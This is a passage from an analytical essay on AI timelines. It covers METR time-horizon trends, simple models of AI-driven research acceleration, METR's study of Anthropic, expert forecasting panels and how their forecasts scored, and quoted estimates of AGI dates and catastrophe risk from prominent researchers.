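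Other measures give some support to the faster trend. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four and found it in three, beginning around the time developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI suggests that the fourth showed no acceleration because its test allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data on that test, so it could easily have missed a change.

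Even a perfectly measured time horizon would leave out much of what people do at work. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer, and a long-serving employee would often be faster. In METR's own tests, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other agents and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes, and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

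Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers seems too strong. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and a quirk in the tasks can hardly explain a more than 1,000-fold increase. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR reports similar exponential trends in these other areas but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

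### When AI does the research

Extrapolating a trend assumes that its causes will continue unchanged. I. J. Good argued that they won't, because machines will take over the work of improving machines. A simple model shows the conditions this would require.

Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that developers get from a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be total research effort to date. Let *r* be the return to research, the number of times *A* doubles each time *R* doubles. Then *A* is proportional to *R*^*r*. If AI does all the research, *R* increases at a rate proportional to *A*, so its percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*/*R*. Since *R* is proportional to *A*^(1/*r*), the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(1 − 1/*r*).

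At *r* = 1, the exponent is zero, so software improves at a steady exponential rate. At *r* = 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so each doubling raises the growth rate by 15% and the next doubling takes 13% less time. At *r* = 0.8, good ideas run out faster than AI researchers improve, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. These differences compound over ten doublings, which amount to roughly a thousandfold improvement.

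| Return to research (*r*) | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Taken literally, the bottom row implies infinite efficiency in under eight years, so physical limits must stop the growth at some point. Nobody knows *r* well enough to pick a row. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated *r* from the history of several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for a chess program and more than 1 for some other fields, with wide margins of error.

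The model also assumes that AI does all the work. As long as people still do part of it, that part limits how fast the whole can go. Kwa, a METR researcher, applies this reasoning to Anthropic, whose staff now write code much faster with AI. If coding used to take half of their time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding would at most double their output. Kwa notes that some METR colleagues disagree with these assumptions.

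### A look inside Anthropic

METR has since examined whether the loop has started at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its researchers studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true multiple could easily be 1.3 or 3.

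Much of the public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes three models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the loop Good described.)

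METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR also considered a hiring spree, a large amount of new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they could have sustained it. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

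Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual gains don't carry over to the whole company. But a factor of 12 can be reconciled with a factor of 2. If AI makes 55% of a company's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the company as a whole goes about twice as fast.

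Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

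Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but METR's public figures do not show that much. Rodriguez describes a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. A single large boost to researchers' productivity would produce this even with *r* below 1. If *r* were above 1 and AI did the research, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of data is too little to tell which is happening. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it is not confident about this.

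METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) points to a similar effect on a single task. In this small pilot, people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, a task whose results are about as easy to check as any in research. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

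### Can AI choose good experiments?

AI research requires running experiments as well as writing code, and experiments need chips. A million AI systems doing research on one shared cluster will spend most of their time waiting for it, unless they can learn more from each experiment. Researchers call the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting results part of "research taste".

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research taste on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test proposes experiments in words, and a second AI, the same one every time, writes the code and reports the results. This separates taste from programming skill. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each problem served as the standard. If a model needs 20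 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

But the quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing went into them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem usually slows down. Suppose an expert takes 40 hours to reach 100 points and spends the last 20 going from 95 to 100. A model that is only slightly better might reach 100 after 20 hours, for a multiplier of 2, and then improve very little. Which measure matters more depends on whether the next advance in AI requires reaching known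 kinds of results sooner or producing results that nobody could reach before.

To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, so the problems may not require original ideas. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half. With so few problems the drop could be chance, but it may matter because real research seldom has a reliable score.

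They put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, using the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads that group. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance rose from 51% to 88% that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that untested skills, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.

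In a second model, by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress sustains itself across most of the plausible range for the return to better researchers if AI does all the work. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

Tests of other parts of taste are less flattering to AI:

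- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design studies better than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers published in four areas of computer science. AI agents fell well short, mainly in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. (An excellent idea that no human pursued counts as a miss, so this partly measures conformity.)

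*IdeaTaste* disagrees with Hall and Myers about which half of the job AI does badly, but both suggest that AI is weaker at the skills *TasteVal* leaves out than at the one it measures. *TasteVal*'s trend is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the speed of research automation than to a best guess at it.

### The case for later dates

People who expect human-level AI decades from now mostly accept that recent progress is fast, but they doubt that it can continue at this speed or that it includes progress on the hard problems.

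Growth in computing power has already slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A thousandfold increase takes less than four years at the first rate and about seven and a half years at the second. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending for long, because it would soon exceed what investors or whole economies can provide.

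Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize and formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, builds on this in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He argues that AI has gained its major abilities one after another, including playing games, using language and reasoning, and that each took a huge increase in computing. He expects that replacing a remote worker will require several more abilities, including staying coherent over long projects and learning on the job. If the rapid growth in computing ends around 2030, he argues, the abilities still missing will arrive much more slowly. Time-horizon results since he wrote count against part of this argument, because AI has become better at long tasks faster than the older trend implied. They are much weaker evidence about learning on the job, since METR's tasks need no prior context.

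Erdil also doubts that software progress could take off without more computing power. Algorithms and computing power have grown together, so it is hard to tell how much progress researchers would make with a fixed stock of chips. They may need ever larger experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. *TasteVal* partly answers this doubt by showing AI getting more out of each hour of computing. But its experiments run on one chip, and an idea that works on one chip can fail on 100,000.

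Physical work could take even longer to automate. Moravec observed that it is easier to give computers an adult's reasoning than a toddler's perception and movement. Erdil's explanation is that movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and mathematical ability over very little time, so we underestimate the difficulty of skills that come to us without effort. A robot also has to practise in real time, or in a simulation that differs from the world, while a program can attempt a coding problem thousands of times in an hour. Slow progress on physical work would delay HLMI and full automation of labor more than AGI, although AI also depends on physical chips and power stations.

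Those who expect AGI soon have more trouble with the gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on tasks that need judgment. Developers can train a model on millions of automatically marked problems, but they have no automatic way to mark a business plan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe this gap as a "growing chasm". They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

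Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models named in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks there than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

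A gap of this kind need not delay AGI by much. If the horizon for ordinary office work is 100 times shorter than for METR's tasks but doubles just as fast, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at a four-month doubling time. A longer doubling time would delay AGI more. At one doubling a year, the 5.75 doublings from three hours to a month would take almost six years instead of two, even with no gap at the start. Naam reports that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR extrapolation. Four months at one company is weak evidence, but if the same difference persists through 2027, forecasts based on benchmark tasks will have to move much later.

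Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that people and organizations will change more slowly than AI's capabilities, and that this will set the pace of its effects. A hospital has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is liable before it can let AI make any diagnoses. They may well be right, but their argument concerns the consequences of AI more than the date when it surpasses people. The definition of HLMI ignores adoption, though slow adoption could still delay HLMI. Developers pay for chips with revenue and money from investors who expect revenue, so if customers are slow to find uses for AI, there will be less money to train the next model.

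## A standing expert panel, and how past forecasts have scored

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, partly to find out whose judgment deserves trust. It puts new questions to the same people about once a month, and some of their forecasts can be checked within a year or two. AI Impacts can't learn this from its surveys because it questions a new sample of researchers each time and rarely asks about the near future.

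### The panel and its scoring

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) count 339 experts in the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They wanted people a government would be likely to consult, so they invited highly cited authors, staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Superforecasters also spend the most time on each survey, a median of 90 minutes, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public.

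In those first rounds, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, and the public expected less than either. For example, the median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. The four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts, with economists no more sceptical than people in the industry, so the disagreement is between individuals rather than between these groups.

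Some groups were more likely than others to accept the invitation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. Employees of top AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for these differences, which barely changes the results. The weighting can't correct for differences within a group, such as if the economists who ignored the invitation think differently from those who accepted.

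Panelists earn more if their forecasts are accurate. The institute uses proper scoring rules, under which an honest forecast gets the best expected score. One such rule, the Brier score, penalizes a forecaster by the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% but reports *q* expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. Reporting 100% instead would raise the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

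This works only if someone can eventually settle the question. Questions about benchmark scores and company revenues are easy to settle. For vaguer ones, such as whether AGI exists, the institute asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will say.

### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its question about AGI, which used top professionals in non-physical jobs as the standard. As mentioned earlier, the experts' medians were an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and a conditional date of 2050. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

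A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the other 20%. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 0.8 puts it back.

| Year | Chance, assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 or 2058 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The middle row assumes that the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, so it reaches 50% seven or eight years later than the headline date. For superforecasters, the overall chance reaches 40% in 2047.

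These products are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. For example, three experts might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, assuming it does come, at 90%, 50% and 20%. The product of the medians, 80% and 50%, is 40%. If the experts rank the same way on both questions, the median of their individual products is also 40%. If they rank differently, it can be as low as 20% or as high as 48%. People who feel sure that AGI will come probably also expect it sooner, so 40% is unlikely to be far off. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

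Panelists are also forecasting a vote. One might expect AGI in 2045 but think that colleagues will take five years to admit it, or that they will get carried away and announce it too soon.

### The correction of November 2025

Predicting the panel's own opinion had already caused trouble. The first version of the LEAP white paper, released on 10 November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. The figure was soon in the press, and Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight. The average expert disagrees* presented it as the chance that the technology companies' timeline would come true.

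The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, compared this to an election, where a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

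The same forecast of a vote share can reflect different beliefs about AI. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 16% chance, and expects 90% of colleagues to vote "rapid" if it happens and 10% to do so if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10%, or about 23%. A panelist who expects colleagues to be unanimous and correct would give the same answer if they thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule, because the expected share of 23% is best under squared error, but 10%, the share in the likelier case, is best under absolute error.

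In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal says the institute uses squared errors, and doubts that many respondents worked any of this out while answering a question three and a half pages long. One superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question, and nobody can now tell which question the others were answering.

The institute's team replied that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so they could never score a direct question. They also pointed out that the mistake affected one of 18 questions and none of the report's main findings, which titotal largely accepts. By 2 December they had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". titotal suggests asking for both the direct probability and the vote. That seems right because it would separate people's views about AI from their views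 about the panel.

Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. That starting point might push all the answers towards fast progress. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

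The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of this. It asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so the 80% is a real probability, and a few eccentric voters can't change the result.

### Scores for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran a separate forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI scored it a year later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored LEAP's forecasts along with his own. He is not a neutral judge, because he sits on the panel and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but most of the outcomes are public numbers.

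| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest's survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), end of 2025 | AI Digest's survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest's survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest's survey | 62% | 82% |
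| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest's survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | LEAP experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming), end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

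The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey were mostly early in their careers and expected HLMI by 2030. They forecast benchmark scores well, but their near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered in the weeks before the announcement.

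LEAP's experts were further off. Only 23% of them expected a FrontierMath score of 90% or more by the end of 2030, and AI reached that score in 2026. The LiveCodeBench Pro result may be less dramatic than it looks. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post points out that 33% means five problems out of 15, and that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each but three different problems between them. The advance was therefore from one problem to five compared with any one of those models, or from three to five compared with all four together. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the best score at the end of 2025.

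The time-horizon forecast failed almost at once, because METR published the 3.1-hour result before the survey closed. The same experts gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks, at 80% success, by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which would happen between late 2026 and early 2027 at METR's measured doubling times of four to seven months. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would require a doubling time of about three years.

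Todd made similar mistakes and gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought in percentage points. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects only two more points next will be far too cautious.

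Revenue deserves more weight than the benchmarks, because developers can train for a test but customers pay only for something they want. Epoch AI attributes part of the 2025 error to the $4.7 billion starting figure shown to respondents, which was months out of date; the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even if respondents had known that and expected revenue to triple, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, well short of the $30.4 billion that the companies reached. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project that many readers found wildly aggressive, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026, however, may be too high.

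The pattern predates LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. On four questions about AI benchmarks, AI specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. For AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did.

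### A Millennium Prize problem, 28 years early

The largest miss concerns mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 as the most important in the field, and mathematicians had solved only one.

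On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. A month later, OpenAI released results on hundreds more problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz) counts 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics among them, with an average of three hours of computing per solution. By the end of November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also listed the Riemann hypothesis among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI.

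LEAP's experts had come closer, though on an easier question. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%. At a constant rate, a 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year, while even odds by 2054 is about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. Todd had said 7% by December 2027. One event with a 4% chance can happen without the forecast being wrong, but these forecasters missed in the same direction on nearly every hard test of mathematics and programming.

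In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI started solving Millennium problems. He objects to people who, now that this has happened, name a new milestone and promise to reconsider when AI reaches it.

He has a point, because a test that sceptics chose in advance is better evidence than one that enthusiasts pick afterwards. But the sceptics presumably chose it because they assumed that a machine able to do such mathematics could do nearly everything else. That assumption has not held up well, since models that excel at mathematics failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong gave them Epoch AI's ordinary work. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* credits the progress in mathematics partly to how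 easy its answers are to check. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that AI is advancing faster than researchers expected, and some evidence that mathematics was a worse proxy for general ability than they thought.

### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known forecasts erred in the other direction. By September 2026, five of the 11 public claims on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had come due, and four of them had failed:

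- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that it would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them.
- Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

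The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

This is a tiny sample from an anonymous site that picks the most attention-grabbing claims, which are probably wrong more often than others. The grading is also debatable. Hinton's forecast was about AI's skill at reading scans, but the site marks it as failed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. The site and Todd can both be right, because a forecast that comes true a year late still misses its deadline.

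Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or total employment by now, and there has been none. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that many economists blame high interest rates, not AI, for rising unemployment among graduates, though they have begun to take the possibility of disruption seriously. The surprise in revenue is compatible with this, because a hundred billion dollars a year is enormous for two young companies but only about 0.3% of American GDP.

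Respondents to AI Digest's survey also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Their forecasts were about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on public concern, so a general reluctance to expect change does not explain all their errors.

### How far to move the long-range dates

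LEAP's panelists have revised their long-range views only modestly. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average for superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than experts did in the 2022 tournament, rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

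Over a longer period, superforecasters have changed their minds more. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their answers from 2022, when the question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. They put the chance at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about three-quarters by 2100. Their 2026 answers work out at 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The comparison is loose because the definition and the judge are different, but their mid-century estimate seems to have doubled while their estimate for 2100 has hardly changed.

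Panelists gave the 2026 dates in May, when they did not yet know of the Navier–Stokes proof or a FrontierMath score of 94%. Two rules of thumb for revising the dates further give very different results. The FrontierMath score that experts expected at the end of 2030 came about four years early, and taking four years off the conditional date of 2050 gives 2046. This treats the surprise as a one-off head start. AI also reached that score at least four times as fast as experts expected, and dividing the remaining 24 years by four gives 2032. This assumes that every remaining obstacle will fall as quickly as FrontierMath did.

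Such results favor early dates only to the extent that people with early dates had expected them more strongly than people with late dates. The 2022 tournament gives a rough measure of that difference. AI specialists gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, compared with the superforecasters' 1%, and they gave about 2.5 times as much probability to the benchmark results that followed. If the surprises since May 2026 favor early dates by the same factor, a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (odds of 2 to 3) would rise to 62.5% (odds of 5 to 3). Applying the factor to the whole curve would move the year by which AGI has an even chance from about 2057 to about 2044.

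The four benchmarks all measure the progress of the same few language models, so their results amount to little more than one surprise. The same is true of the successes in mathematics and programming in 2026. Multiplying the ratios for the four benchmarks, as if they were independent, would give a factor of about 65 instead of 2.5.

The factor could also be close to 1. The AI Futures Project notes that respondents to AI Digest's survey were about right on benchmarks, which might naively suggest that their HLMI date of 2030 is about right too. However, Epoch AI found that respondents with later dates had scored at least as well. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also had no clear relation to estimates of long-term risks, though those estimates were of catastrophe, not of when AGI arrives. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found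 that all had moved their dates earlier and none looked especially reliable.

A revision of zero to about 13 years is therefore defensible, and a reasonable middle position would reach even odds in the late 2040s. Dates around 2030 need an extra premise, such as AI greatly speeding up its own development, and errors in forecasting benchmarks are weak evidence for that premise. LEAP could help by asking more about where forecasters who expect early dates disagree with those who expect late ones. Asking whether an AI can hold down an ordinary remote job for six months, learning as it goes, would separate the two groups better than asking about another mathematics score.

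## What prominent researchers and company leaders say

Unlike LEAP's panelists, who all answer the same question in the same month, well-known researchers and company leaders answer whatever interviewers ask, in their own terms. Many of their most quoted figures are about catastrophe rather than the date when AI surpasses people. The table separates the two kinds of figures and gives the date of each statement where it is known.

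| Person | When, or how likely, AI is to surpass humans | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, deep-learning pioneer | 5 to 20 years (May 2023); perhaps 10 or less (September 2026) | About 10% for extinction within a decade (September 2026) |
| Yoshua Bengio, deep-learning pioneer | Human-level AI within 20 years, possibly within a few (July 2023) | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that can replace all human AI researchers: probably in 2027 (November 2026) | 70% (June 2024) |
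| Ege Erdil, Mechanize | Intelligence explosion before 2029: about 20% | – |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | – |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | Superintelligence in 12 to 18 months (October 2026) | 1 in 3 for extinction within ten years (October 2026) |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | – | A coin flip for AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can (November 2026) |
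| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute | – | About 50% that everyone dies (October 2026) |
| Max Tegmark, MIT | – | "Way above 50%" for losing control within decades, if the race is unfettered (September 2026) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | – | Over 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade (September 2026) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI on the level of Nobel laureates by early 2027 (March 2025) | 10–25% for a civilizational catastrophe |
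| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" (September 2024) | – |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Smarter than any person by the end of 2026 or 2027 (January 2026) | 10–20% for the end of humanity (March 2024) |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Human-level AI in several years, if not a decade (October 2024) | – |

### From decades to years

Hinton used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. In spring 2023 he left Google to talk freely about the risks. That May he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. One of his reasons was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned, which brains can't do.

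*“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in September 2026 Hinton said his estimate had fallen from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten or less. The article presents these as the time left before a possible catastrophe, but the first range is the one he used to give for machines smarter than people, which makes his latest estimate harder to interpret. He did not explain the latest change.

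That month a BBC presenter asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. He also said that 1% would be "very foolish" and that nobody knows how to give a sensible figure, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

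In October, Hinton told the Guardian that the risk was 10% to 20% over the next few decades. A steady risk of 10% a decade would reach 27% after three decades (1 − 0.9³), so his two answers are consistent only if he expects the danger to fall after the first ten years. He probably wasn't doing that calculation. He said he wasn't making a prediction, only conveying that the risk is real and serious, and noted that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. He was answering Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, who had complained that the number had no basis in science or research, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Huang is right that the number doesn't come from research, and Hinton himself has called such estimates gut feelings. But Huang offers no calculation that gives a lower number.

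Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI, which people had thought was decades or even centuries away, could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. He has since compared the current path to Russian roulette, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, states that today's deployed systems cannot take control of humanity. He worries about their successors, especially systems that act on their own as well as answer questions.

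Both men moved within months of ChatGPT's release, as did the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

### Out to 2030 and back

Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI, has often updated his published estimates. His median for AGI was 2027 at the start of 2025 and 2028 by April, when his group published *AI 2027*. It moved to the end of 2029 in August, to about 2030 in November, and to December 2030 in January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

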